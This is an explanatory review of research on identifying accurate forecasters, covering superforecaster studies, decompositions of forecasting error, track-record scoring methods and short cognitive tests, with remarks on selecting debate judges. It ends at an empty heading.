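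Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found in *Bias, Information, Noise* that with about ten days left before a question was settled, superforecasters' probabilities for change fell too low, and they became more biased than ordinary trained teams. The researchers suspect that some superforecasters were trying to win the tournament instead of giving their honest probabilities.

To see why this could work, suppose that an event has a 5% chance of happening and a forecaster says 0.5%.

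| | Says 5% | Says 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the event does not happen (95% of the time) | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Score if it happens (5% of the time) | 1.805 | 1.980 |
| Average score | 0.095 | 0.099 |

The exaggerated forecast gets a worse Brier score on average, by design. But it beats the honest forecast 95% of the time, so a forecaster who cares only about coming first may take the risk.

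There is little evidence that superforecasters exaggerated their forecasts to improve their rank. Of the events they gave an average probability below 5% five days before the question closed, 1% happened, compared with none for the trained teams' equivalent forecasts. The comparison covered 140 questions, so 1% is probably a single event. A rate of 1% is also roughly what we should expect if those forecasts averaged 1%. Paying judges by rank still gives them an incentive to exaggerate, and some probably will.

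### Bias, information and noise

Superforecasters had better Brier scores than other forecasters, but those scores don't show which kinds of error they reduced. Satopää and colleagues built a statistical model to divide forecasting error into three sources. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Lack of information is a failure to pick up on things that help predict the outcome. Noise is variation in a person's forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

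They illustrate the differences with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads, which is 25%. The table follows their example and adds each forecaster's expected Brier score.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the tosses | Always 25% | 0.375 |
| Sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.25 |
| Knows nothing and thinks heads has a 60% chance | Always 36% | 0.40 |
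| Sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first | 0% or 50% | 0.50 |
| Sees the first toss and an unrelated one, and mistakes them for the pair | 0% or 100% | 0.50 |

The person who sees an unrelated toss is unbiased, because their forecasts average 25%. But two heads come up a quarter of the time whether this person says 0% or 50%, so they do worse than someone who knows nothing.

The last forecaster has the same useful information as the one who sees only the first toss, but noise worsens the score from 0.25 to 0.50. Two-thirds of that difference comes from worse calibration and one-third from worse resolution. When this forecaster says 100%, two heads come up only half the time. Noise therefore makes people look overconfident, and in the model overconfidence is a form of noise, not bias.

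Real events are not coin tosses, so the model imagines that all the evidence for and against an event adds up to a single number, Z. The event happens if Z is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of Z, called F. Both numbers follow bell curves, and Z has a variance of 1. The three quantities are then

- bias = average of F − average of Z
- information = covariance of F and Z
- noise = variance of F − covariance of F and Z

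Covariance measures how much two numbers move together. Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 would mean the forecaster has all the evidence. The forecaster is assumed to be unaware of their own bias and noise, so they turn F into a probability as if both were zero.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to yes-or-no questions that had been open for at most 180 days. They arranged every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo and looked at forecasts made thirty days before the outcome. The scores are again on the 0-to-2 scale.

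| | Untrained individuals | Trained teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | 0.22 | −0.09 |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Average Brier score | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The positive bias means that ordinary forecasters expected too much change. The estimates imply that untrained individuals gave change an average probability of 37% and superforecasters 21%, when it happened about 20% of the time.

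Noise accounted for about half of the superforecasters' predicted advantage over trained teams, bias for 30% and information for 19%. The split was similar when the researchers compared superforecasters with untrained individuals. They calculated these shares by replacing the other group's values for noise, bias and information with the superforecasters' values one at a time. The order of replacement affects the result, so they averaged over all six orders.

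The researchers conclude that superforecasters succeed more through discipline than through unusually clever readings of the news. In the model, the probability that superforecasters had less noise than trained teams is practically 100%. The evidence that they had less bias is weaker, with a probability of 73%.

Part of this result follows from how superforecasters are selected. People whose forecasts change for no good reason rarely finish in the top 2%, so a group chosen for good scores will have little noise in its forecasts. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that any other result would be surprising. The comparison also can't show whether superforecasters were steady to begin with or became steadier because they could see their teammates' forecasts.

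The model also fits the scores imperfectly. Its estimates imply average Brier scores of about 0.49 for untrained individuals and 0.26 for superforecasters, both much worse than the scores in the table. The ranking of the three sources may still be right, and versions of the model without noise or without bias predicted new data less well. But the exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking.

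If superforecasters differ from other forecasters mainly in being less noisy, an organiser may not need them. Averaging the probabilities of several ordinary judges cancels out much of their noise, but not a bias they share, such as a tendency to favour confident debaters.

### A challenge to the tournament results

*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2025), published in *Psychological Science*, questions whether the tournament's scores measured forecasting ability. It reanalyses the first two years with item response theory, a method from test design. The method estimates each person's ability together with how well each question distinguishes between people of different ability. An easy arithmetic problem, for instance, helps to separate weak students from average ones but not average ones from excellent ones. The method can also adjust for other things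 that affect scores.

Once the reanalysis controlled for such extraneous variables, the effects of teams and training on estimated ability shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed. Superforecasters also differed from other forecasters in traits associated with strategic responding. The paper concludes that these findings make it difficult to identify why superforecasters perform better.

Moore and colleagues explain that tournament forecasters who worked alone and skipped a question received the median score of the other people in the same condition. This gave them a reason to answer only when they expected to beat the median. Suppose that Rosa and Ben are equally good forecasters, but Ben answers everything and Rosa skips the questions that puzzle her. Rosa will probably finish higher on the leaderboard. Her higher rank reflects some valuable self-knowledge, but it doesn't show that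 her probabilities are better than Ben's on the same questions.

The reanalysis is less damaging to the claims about teams and training. Random assignment had already made those comparisons fair, and adjusting for something that happened after assignment can hide a real effect. For example, if teams make people more accurate by getting them to update more often, comparing only people who update equally often will make teams seem to have no effect. How serious this problem is depends on which variables the best-fitting models included.

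Superforecasters may have scored well partly because they could choose their questions and wait for news before answering. Random assignment doesn't rule this out, because nobody was assigned to the top 2% at random. The problem matters more for debate than for forecasting, because judges usually can't do either.

Strategy probably does not fully explain superforecasters' advantage, since ability and knowledge still predicted accuracy when Mellers and colleagues scored only first forecasts. But that analysis covered forecasters in general and did not remove the benefit of skipping hard questions.

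### Superforecasters and experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave superforecasters less room to gain from frequent updating. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others experts on artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The tournament focused mostly on long-term risks, but 38 of its questions had answers by mid-2025.

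The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the tournament's near-term questions. Both were substantially more accurate than a comparison group of educated members of the public.

Superforecasters matched specialists without having been chosen for their knowledge of the subject, which suggests that their skill extends beyond the kind of political question on which they earned the title. But both groups took part in a tournament built around persuasion, so superforecasters may have learned from the experts' arguments. That would matter less for debate, where a judge's job is to learn from other people's arguments.

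The comparison with educated members of the public is harder to interpret because superforecasters differ from them in motivation and experience as well as skill. A comparison with ordinary tournament forecasters would better show what distinguishes those who finish in the top 2%.

The two groups could also differ in accuracy despite the tie, because there were only 38 questions. If the gap between their Brier scores varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.20, the margin of error on the average gap would be about 0.06, half the difference between trained teams and superforecasters in the earlier tournament. The true margin could be wider, because forecasts on the same subject can all be wrong for the same reason.

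Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in artificial intelligence and overestimated improvements in climate technology. The superforecasters made these mistakes despite their records of accuracy on political questions. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would not have corrected the errors, because they ran in the same direction.

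## Past accuracy compared with traits as a predictor

An organiser looking for good forecasters can test applicants or check their past accuracy. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu measured both in the same people, so they could compare the two as predictors and see how long a track record must be before it predicts better than the tests. A clear advantage of tests is that they can be given to new applicants, who have no track record. Researchers call this lack of a record the cold start problem.

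### Volunteers and paid workers

The data come from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which IARPA launched in 2017 to find good ways to combine human forecasts with machine models. Three research groups competed, and forecasters were randomly assigned to one of them. Forecasters in IARPA's earlier tournament had more choice of group, so a group's reputation could have attracted unusual people.

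In the first season, 1,939 unpaid volunteers spent about 50 minutes on tests, but most then never made a forecast. The researchers analysed the 326 volunteers, about one in six of those tested, who made at least five forecasts on the season's 188 questions.

The volunteers took the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), the Berlin Numeracy Test, a set of matrix puzzles, and a number-series test with problems such as finding the missing number in 2, 6, 18, _, 162. They also filled in questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) and need for cognition. Finally, they judged 50 true-or-false statements about politics and said how confident they were in each answer.

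The second season had 398 questions and 547 forecasters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The forecasters took a shorter set of tests and had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session to be paid. Only 11% had a bachelor's degree.

The table gives each measure's correlation with forecasting skill. Higher skill scores are better here, so helpful traits have positive correlations.

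| Measure | Volunteers | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| CRT | .20 | not used |
| Number series | .17 | .30 |
| Berlin Numeracy Test | .15 | .25 |
| Matrix puzzles | .11 | not used |
| AOT | .18 | .02 |
| Need for cognition | .14 | not used |
| Political knowledge | .09 | .11 |
| Overconfidence on the knowledge quiz | −.15 | −.14 |
| Education | .13 | −.08 |

The earlier tournament left open how well numeracy predicts accuracy because its numeracy test was too easy. Results from the Berlin numeracy test help to answer this question. The test had a reliability of about .7 in both seasons and predicted accuracy roughly as well as the other ability tests.

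Together, traits and demographics (age, gender and education) explained 14% of the lasting differences between volunteers and 11% of those between paid workers. Lasting differences are those that remain after using a statistical model to remove much of the luck, so these percentages are higher than the squared correlations in the table would suggest.

Education accounted for nearly half of the 14% among volunteers and for none of the 11% among paid workers, probably because so few of the workers had degrees. The details of the breakdown for paid workers are hard to trust, because AOT accounts for about a quarter of what the model explained even though AOT scores had almost no correlation with skill.

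### Estimating skill when people answer different questions

Unlike students taking the same exam, forecasters can answer different questions at different times, so comparing their average scores can be unfair. Those who answer later have an advantage because forecasting gets easier as the outcome approaches.

The researchers first rescaled the accuracy of each forecast, because most Brier scores are small but a few are very large, so one very inaccurate forecast can dominate a person's average. For questions with two possible answers, they took the probability the person assigned to the correct answer and converted it to a position on a bell curve. A probability of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 98% becomes about 2 and 16% becomes −1.

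The researchers then estimated each person's skill by three methods. The simplest standardises rescaled accuracy within each question and then averages it for each person, much as Mellers and colleagues did with Brier scores. This adjusts for the difficulty of the questions but not for when people made their forecasts.

| | Time of forecast | Probability given to the correct answer | What most people said at that time | Rescaled difference |
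|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | Twelve weeks before | 70% | 60% | +0.27 |
| Julia | One week before | 85% | 90% | −0.25 |

Julia does better on the simple average because her forecast of 85% was closer to the truth than Omar's 70%. But Omar was more accurate than other people who forecast when he did, while Julia was less accurate than those who forecast when she did.

A hierarchical model corrects for this. It treats the rescaled accuracy of each forecast as a sum:

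accuracy = person's skill + easiness of the question + effect of the time remaining + luck

The model estimates these quantities together from everybody's forecasts. It treats the forecasters as members of one population, which pulls the estimate for someone with few forecasts towards the average. If Omar has made five excellent forecasts and somebody else has made fifty equally good ones, the model gives Omar the lower score, because luck could more easily explain his record.

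Item response theory goes further and lets questions differ in how much they reveal about skill. The researchers used this version:

accuracy = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀) × e^(−b₂ × t) + λ × θ + luck

The time remaining before the outcome is t. An average forecaster's expected accuracy on the question rises from b₀ long before the outcome to b₁ just before it, and b₂ determines how concentrated the rise is near the end. The person's skill is θ, which is 0 for an average forecaster and 1 for someone one standard deviation better. The question's λ measures how much skill matters on it.

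Suppose an average forecaster would assign a 50% probability to the correct answer on each of two questions. If λ is 0.1 for the first question, a forecaster with a skill of 1 would assign about 54%, so a good answer is weak evidence of skill. If λ is 1 for the second, the same forecaster would assign 84%. The model therefore gives more weight to results on the second question.

### How quickly a track record overtakes the tests

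To see how the balance changes over a season, the researchers ordered the first season's questions by when their outcomes became known. They estimated the volunteers' skill from the first ten questions, then the first twenty, and so on up to eighty. Each time, they predicted accuracy on questions 81 to 188 from this estimate, test scores, demographics and how active the person had been.

In the first season, the model that used item response theory explained 57% of the differences between forecasters after eighty questions. In the second season, it took two hundred questions to reach 53%. In both seasons, past performance was contributing more than the tests by the time twenty questions had resolved.

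Twenty is the number of questions whose outcomes were known, not the number each person had answered. By that point, the volunteers had made an average of 36 forecasts each, counting updates, while the paid workers had made nine.

The record of past performance included how many forecasts people had made as well as how accurate they were. Among volunteers, the number of forecasts was the best predictor until about forty questions had resolved, which fits the earlier finding that frequent updaters are more accurate. Among the paid workers, whose pay depended on making a minimum number of forecasts, past accuracy was the best predictor in the record from the start.

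The researchers also ran a stricter test, using questions that had played no part in building the model. For the volunteers, they estimated skill from the first 60 questions, used the next 64 to set each predictor's weight, and tested the predictions on the last 64. For the paid workers, the three sets had 150, 150 and 98 questions. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual accuracy.

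| Prediction based on | Volunteers | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Traits only | .22 | .21 |
| Past performance, simple average | .28 | .48 |
| Past performance, hierarchical model | .36 | .55 |
| Past performance, item response theory | .41 | .55 |
| Item response theory and traits | .39 | .54 |

With a correlation of .21, someone in the top half on the tests has about a 57% chance of being in the top half for accuracy. With a correlation of .55, the chance is about 69%. These correlations are a better guide to choosing people than the percentages of variance explained (57% and 53%), because anyone using a track record has to predict results on new questions.

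Adding the tests to a good track record did not improve the predictions. Among volunteers, however, track records scored with a simple average or a hierarchical model were not clearly better predictors than the tests, since chance could explain the differences. In that season, only track records scored with item response theory clearly beat the tests. Many volunteers had answered few questions, so their records depended heavily on luck.

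A rough calculation shows how many questions a record needs to be reliable. The paid workers answered 55 questions each on average, and their skill estimates from the hierarchical model correlated .60 between the earlier and later halves of the season's questions. If about 27 questions give a reliability of .60, then by the Spearman-Brown formula, ten questions would give about .36, twenty about .53 and seventy about .80.

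A track record also becomes less predictive as it gets older. In the Good Judgment Project, the accuracy scores of 515 people who forecast alone correlated .74 between two random halves of their questions, according to Atanasov and Himmelstein. Leaderboard ranks correlated only .37 and .44 from one season to the next. The season-to-season correlations in the project's prediction markets were lower still, at .25 and .18, so a person's market earnings are a poor substitute for scored probabilities.

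### Why the elaborate methods gained little

The correlations favor allowing for the timing of forecasts. The two methods that did so, item response theory and the hierarchical model, predicted individuals' later accuracy significantly better than the simple average in both seasons. Item response theory was not significantly better than the hierarchical model in either season, and it could take an hour or more to run, while the hierarchical model took seconds.

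The differences between the methods nearly disappeared when the researchers used them to combine forecasts, giving forecasters with higher predicted skill more weight in the crowd's average. The Brier scores below are for the combined forecasts, and lower is better.

| Weights based on | Volunteers | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (everyone counts equally) | 0.271 | 0.339 |
| Traits only | 0.239 | 0.331 |
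| Past performance, simple average | 0.251 | 0.323 |
| Past performance, hierarchical model | 0.240 | 0.324 |
| Past performance, item response theory | 0.238 | 0.324 |

The three methods' skill estimates correlated between .74 and .91, so they give most people similar weights. The remaining differences have little effect on an average over a few hundred people, because moving some weight from one fairly good forecaster to another hardly changes the result. Most of the benefit of weighting came from having some valid way to tell skilled from unskilled forecasters. Among volunteers, the tests did this well enough that weights based on them improved the crowd's score by 12%.

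Item response theory can even do worse when people answer few of the available questions, since it must estimate several numbers for every question. When Atanasov and Himmelstein applied it to the 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters, the resulting skill scores were very consistent between halves of the questions (.89) but correlated only .22 with accuracy on the other half. They think details such as how a researcher treats skipped questions matter a great deal, and they recommend simpler scores for tournaments where most people skip most questions.

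Debate organisers can avoid much of this difficulty by having every candidate judge the same practice debates, each with a known answer. Nobody then gains by choosing easy questions or waiting for news, and a plain average should do nearly as well as a model.

### What did not carry over to paid workers

The second season is more relevant to recruiting judges because it used paid workers, and screening would be most useful if it worked for ordinary people hired to do a job. The ability tests did at least as well with these workers as with volunteers, perhaps because the workers varied more in ability. The questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) failed, and its reliability was .24, compared with .64 among people who took the first season's tests.

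Some workers may have clicked through the statements quickly to get to the paid work. But low reliability does not fully explain the loss of predictive power. By Spearman's correction, a fall in reliability from .64 to .24 should have cut the correlation with skill from .18 to about .11, but the correlation was .02. With 547 people, chance could account for part of that gap.

The paid workers were also much more overconfident on the political knowledge quiz, with an average overconfidence score of .15, compared with .02 among volunteers. By the researchers' cut-offs, 67% of the workers and 39% of the volunteers were overconfident, while 27% of the workers and 41% of the volunteers were well calibrated.

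However, the two groups took different versions of the quiz. The researchers cut it from 50 statements to 15 for the second season, and if those 15 were harder, that alone would make the workers look more overconfident. The short quiz also had a reliability of zero as a measure of political knowledge. Even so, a gap this large is a reason not to assume that paid recruits will be as well calibrated as the volunteers in forecasting tournaments.

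### Test questions with known answers

The knowledge quiz was also meant to solve the cold start problem by measuring calibration directly. If people who are overconfident about political facts are also overconfident about political events, a short quiz could identify them before they make any forecasts.

People who were more overconfident on the quiz tended to be slightly less skilled at forecasting, with a correlation of about −.15 in both seasons. But when the researchers included the other measures, quiz overconfidence accounted for only 7% of what traits and demographics explained among volunteers and 3% among paid workers. They call the evidence for the quiz's usefulness inconsistent.

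Luck may be part of the problem. If people get about 70% of the statements right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation in overconfidence of roughly .12 on a quiz of 15 statements, where the observed figure was .15. On the longer quiz, luck would produce a standard deviation of about .07, compared with the observed .09. On both quizzes, around half or more of the variance in overconfidence could be due to luck.

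Knowledge of politics also lowers the overconfidence score, as knowledge of geography did in the laboratory quizzes. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that, in the first two seasons of the Good Judgment Project, the number of correct answers on a knowledge test predicted forecasting accuracy at least as well as calibration on the same test did, so asking people how sure they were apparently added little.

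The idea behind the quiz comes from Roger Cooke's "classical model" of 1991. Before experts give the judgments that matter, they answer test questions from their own field to which only the organiser knows the answers. They usually answer with ranges for quantities such as how many days a past flood lasted. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value about nine times in ten is well calibrated, but anyone can achieve that with very wide ranges. The method therefore also rewards narrow ranges, and it gives more weight to experts who do well on both measures when the organiser combines everyone's judgments.

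Unlike Cooke's method, the tournament quiz used true-or-false statements instead of ranges, it covered politics all over the world, and most of the people who took it were not experts. Haran and colleagues found that the same people can be well calibrated when they choose between answers and badly overconfident when they give ranges, so results from one format may not apply to the other. The tournament researchers describe the quiz as a narrow attempt at Cooke's method and suggest a fuller comparison. Its weak results are therefore not strong evidence against the method.

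Cooke's approach fits debate well in one respect, because its test questions resemble the real task. A judge would be tested on finished debates with known answers rather than on political facts.

### Whether calibration carries over

Most of these results concern accuracy. There is less evidence on whether a record of good calibration predicts later calibration, but it is fairly encouraging. Among the 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters, calibration error on one half of the questions correlated .67 with calibration error on the other half. The corresponding correlation for resolution was .74.

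The .67 is probably somewhat too high. Chance makes calibration error look larger for people who answered few questions, and those people had few questions in both halves. Part of the agreement between the halves could therefore reflect how many questions people answered.

Calibration seems to carry over less well to new subjects. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that in Tetlock's long study of political experts, calibration inside an expert's speciality correlated .39 with calibration outside it. Calibration on short-term questions correlated .53 with calibration on long-term ones. The correlations for resolution were slightly lower, at .31 and .44.

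An organiser could therefore expect a judge who is well calibrated on debates about software to be better than average, but not reliably good, on debates about medicine. Tetlock's experts were forecasting political events in both cases, and accuracy may carry over less well from forecasting to judging arguments.

### Agreement with other forecasters

Outcomes can take months or years to arrive, and some never do. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to score people without using outcomes. The most successful so far measures how close a person's probabilities are to those of other forecasters.

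The method relies on the fact that a crowd's combined forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members. Suppose that a person gives an event the probability p, the crowd gives it c, and the crowd is well calibrated. The person's expected Brier score is then

expected Brier score = 2 × (p − c)² + 2 × c × (1 − c)

The second term is the same for everyone who answers the question, so people differ only in the first, called the proxy score. If the crowd says 70%, someone who says 60% has a proxy score of 0.02, and someone who says 20% has a proxy score of 0.50. The organiser can calculate these scores on the day people answer.

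Proxy scores predict accuracy well. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's analysis of 515 forecasters, a person's proxy score on one half of the questions correlated .60 with their accuracy on the other half. The correlation was .52 when the scores used only first forecasts, which are available almost immediately. Past accuracy was a stronger predictor, at .74, while fluid intelligence (.27) and actively open-minded thinking (.10) were much weaker.

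A statistical procedure then selected the best combination of predictors that can be measured without knowing outcomes. It gave the most weight to first-forecast proxy scores, followed by willingness to give probabilities far from 50%, and gave some weight to small and frequent updates. Intelligence received almost no weight, and political knowledge, actively open-minded thinking, education and self-rated expertise received none.

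In a smaller study described in the same paper, 175 people forecast eleven events in politics, economics and public health. Proxy scores on five or six of the questions correlated .44 on average with accuracy on the rest. The scores identified poor forecasters somewhat better than excellent ones.

This weakness follows from the formula. Someone with good reason to say 95% when the crowd says 70% gets a proxy score of 0.125, which is worse than the score of someone who says 60% for no particular reason. Agreement with the crowd is a good sign of accuracy when most errors are individual mistakes, but the proxy score penalises people who are right when the crowd is wrong.

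If a dishonest debater finds an argument that misleads most judges in a debate, the few who see through it will have the worst proxy scores. An organiser who selected judges by agreement with their peers would then remove the judges who are most needed.

The organiser could reduce this danger by comparing candidates with judges who have good track records, or with experts who have studied the question without hearing the debate. In a related technique, people predict what a group of skilled forecasters will say and are rewarded for being close. The newsletter article *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* says this is almost as effective as scoring people against real outcomes, but notes that it normally requires a large sample of forecasts from other people. The next section covers the test named in the title, a short test meant to work without a tournament.

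Agreement could also stop predicting accuracy once candidates know they will be scored on it, because they would have a reason to guess what others will say. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters were trying to be accurate, since their scores depended on outcomes.

### Coherence of a person's probabilities

Another signal is coherence, which can be measured without knowing outcomes or comparing a person with others. Probabilities are coherent if they follow the rules of probability. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a 30% chance should give no rain 70%, and should rate an earthquake in the next five years at least as likely as one in the next year. Many of the Uppsala participants broke such a rule by rating two statements as more likely to both be true than one of them was on its own.

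Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, introduced the Coherence Forecasting Scale, which tests how well people understand and apply such rules. In three forecasting tournaments with rewards for accuracy, one of them on a public website, people with higher scores made more accurate forecasts. In all three, the scale explained more of the differences in accuracy than any other trait or demographic measure in the study.

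In an earlier poster by Ho and Budescu (2020), the coherence scores of 243 forecasters on the website Good Judgment Open correlated .41 with accuracy, which was higher than the correlations for numeracy and cognitive reflection. When people took different versions of the coherence test a week apart, their scores correlated between .66 and .76.

Atanasov and Himmelstein report an even higher correlation with accuracy of .50 for the eighteen-item version of the test, and .39 for a nine-item version. That study had only 75 forecasters, so the true value behind the .50 could plausibly be anywhere from about .3 to .65. In work from the same group, the number-series and Berlin tests had correlations of .34 and .28.

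If these results hold up, coherence is the best single test for people without a track record. But most of the results come from the people who developed the coherence scale, so more independent studies would help. The scale is also closely related to numeracy, and may predict accuracy well partly because it tests the kind of arithmetic that forecasters use.

Coherence does not guarantee calibration. Someone in a desert who gives rain a 90% chance and no rain a 10% chance every day is coherent but almost always wrong. The tournaments compared coherence with accuracy, so they don't show how much of coherence's predictive power comes from calibration.

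Coherence has a practical advantage over intelligence tests and quizzes because an organiser can check it during real debates, even when nobody knows the correct answer. For example, the organiser could ask a judge for the probability that a subclaim is true and, later, for the probability that it is false. If the answers add to 130%, at least one is wrong.

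## Short tests built to find good forecasters

The coherence scale is one of many short tests that might identify good forecasters who have no track record. Mark Himmelstein and colleagues, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, gave people many of these tests and compared the scores with the participants' forecasting accuracy. Their preprint, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, presents a one-hour test that they say explains 75% of the variance in accuracy. The tests that Mellers and colleagues gave before their tournament explained about 10%.

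### Tasks and forecasts

The new test combines cognitive tasks with forecasts of real events. It reuses many tasks from earlier studies, including matrix puzzles, number series, the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), the Berlin Numeracy Test and the coherence scale that Ho and colleagues developed. In other tasks, people read graphs or choose between products by following a stated rule.

The forecasts are of quantities, not yes-or-no events. Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues give the example, in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, of the change in American food prices over the twelve months to May 2024. People answer with five increasing numbers, called quantiles, each with a fixed chance that the outcome will be lower. If someone's 90% quantile is 4%, they think there is a 90% chance that food prices will rise by less than 4%.

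The penalty for each number depends on how far it was from the outcome and on which side. For a quantile with a chance q of being above the outcome, it is

- q × distance, if the outcome is higher than the number
- (1 − q) × distance, if the outcome is lower

If prices rise by 3%, the penalty for the 90% quantile of 4% is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If they rise by 5%, the penalty is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because the forecaster had called an outcome above 4% unlikely. People get the best score on average by giving the quantiles they actually believe. Setti and colleagues also divide errors by how much each series has varied in the past, so that a miss on petrol prices can count the same as a miss on inflation.

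The test takes a person an hour, but an organiser can't score the forecasts until their outcomes are known, which in the main study was a month after the last survey. The organiser can score only the cognitive tasks on the same day.

### Comparing proportions and revising probabilities

According to the preprint, sensitivity to base rates and Bayesian reasoning predict accuracy even after controlling for traditional measures of intelligence. A base rate is how common something is, before considering any evidence about the particular case. Bayesian reasoning means revising a probability by the right amount when evidence arrives.

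Denominator neglect is the habit of comparing counts when only proportions matter. In a typical problem, a person chooses one of two bowls and wins a prize by drawing a red bean without looking. The small bowl has 1 red bean out of 10, and the large bowl has 9 out of 100. The small bowl gives a better chance of winning, 10% against 9%, but nine winning beans look more attractive than one. The arithmetic is easy, so a wrong answer probably means the person followed a first impression, as in the bat-and-ball problem. People who misread Kahan and colleagues' handgun table made much the same mistake.

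In the classic task on Bayesian updating, one bag contains 70 red chips and 30 blue, and another contains 30 red and 70 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random, draws four chips from it, putting each one back, and gets three red and one blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds of the mostly red bag by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the odds are (7/3)² to 1, or a probability of 84%. Most people give a lower probability.

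If nine out of ten bags in the store are mostly blue, the odds that a bag is mostly red start at 1 to 9, and the same four chips raise the probability to only 38%. Someone who ignores the base rate still says 84%.

This test resembles judging a debate more than a matrix puzzle does, because a judge also has to revise an opinion as arguments come in. But the chips are drawn at random, and everyone knows how strong the evidence from each one is. A debater arguing for the red bag will show the red chips and not mention any blue ones.

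People can learn some of these skills. The Good Judgment Project's training included a warning against neglecting base rates, and *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones each year. Some low scorers may therefore be worth training.

### What the 75% refers to

Setti and colleagues ran seven waves of surveys, a week apart, with 1,194 participants. They decided in advance to use forecasts from waves 2, 4 and 6 to predict accuracy in waves 1 and 7. The 75% therefore probably describes how well the test predicts the same people's accuracy on similar questions a few weeks earlier or later.

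If the 75% is an ordinary squared correlation, the correlation is .87, which is remarkably high. Even a test that measured exactly the right ability would reach only about that level if luck limited the reliability of both the test and the accuracy scores to .87. The 75% may instead refer to the differences that remain after a statistical model has removed much of the luck, as some of the percentages from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition did. In that case, an organiser using the raw scores would see a weaker relation.

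According to an earlier account, the test explained more than 60% of the variance, and the cognitive tasks alone explained around 40%. That account seems to describe an earlier version of the preprint. The seventh and eighth versions of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* both report the 75% figure. After the earlier version, the researchers may have changed which tasks they selected or how they calculated the figure.

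On either figure, a good part of the test's success comes from using forecasts to predict other forecasts, so the test is in effect a very short track record combined with cognitive tests. The 40% figure, which corresponds to a correlation of about .63, is more relevant for someone who needs judges this week.

Two-thirds of the superforecasters who took the test scored above its 75th percentile, so a cut-off there would exclude a third of them. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. Good forecasters may be more common than the tournament's 2% suggests, but the questions may also be too simple to show what makes superforecasters unusual.

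### How much testing is enough

In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) examined the cognitive tasks separately from the forecasts. They used data from the main study and from a pilot study with 170 people recruited on Facebook. In both studies, participants took thirteen tests that gave twenty scores. They also forecast 15 quantities in the pilot and 36 in the main study.

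The combined test score correlated −.71 with forecasting error in the pilot and about −.67 in the main study. At a correlation of −.67, someone in the top half on the tests would have about a 73% chance of being in the top half for accuracy.

The .71 comes from a statistical model of the tests, but a plain average of the twenty scores did almost as well, at .70. The researchers then tried shorter sets of tests on the pilot data.

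| Tests | Minutes | Correlation with forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| CRT, two denominator-neglect tests, Berlin numeracy, vocabulary, number series | 17 | −.61 |
| The same, plus matrix puzzles and another test of completing patterns | 38 | −.67 |
| All twenty scores | 103 | −.70 |

The first 17 minutes of testing provide most of the benefit. Choosing and evaluating the tests on the same people probably didn't inflate this result much. Merkle and colleagues chose tests by how much information they gave per minute about the ability that all the tests share, without considering how well each test predicted forecasting accuracy.

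The denominator-neglect tests predicted accuracy surprisingly well. Each takes only two or three minutes, yet scores on the first one alone correlated above .5 with accuracy. Scores on the two versions also correlated strongly with CRT scores (.66 and .63), but much less with scores on the Berlin test (about .25). The tests may therefore be a better measure of whether people stop to think than of their skill with numbers.

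### Choosing the next test

An adaptive test chooses each task in light of the person's earlier answers, as some university entrance exams do. It tries to avoid tasks whose result it can already predict. For a question with a right and a wrong answer, a standard measure of what the answer will reveal is

information = a² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the person's chance of answering correctly and a is how strongly success depends on ability. The product p × (1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 95%. For the same a, a question therefore provides about a fifth as much information about the person when p is 95% as when it is 50%.

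Merkle and colleagues treated each whole test as a single question, using a formula for scores that can fall anywhere between a minimum and a maximum. The procedure starts everyone on the test that is most informative about an average person. It then estimates the person's ability from the result, picks the unused test most informative at that level, and repeats. It can also divide each test's information by the minutes it takes, which moves slow tests such as the matrix puzzles towards the end.

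The researchers tested this by replaying the results of 146 pilot participants who had finished everything, revealing each score only when the procedure required it. They used the main study to work out how informative each test was. Taking time into account helped mainly between about 25 and 50 minutes of testing, and additional tests added little after about an hour.

Tailoring the order of the tests to each person mattered less than one might expect. Everyone started with the denominator neglect test, and most people then took the others in much the same order. Merkle and colleagues suggest that a single fixed order, or one each for low, average and high scorers, might be enough. An organiser can therefore get most of the benefit from a short list of quick tests, without special software.

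### Weak forecasters, strong forecasters and calibration

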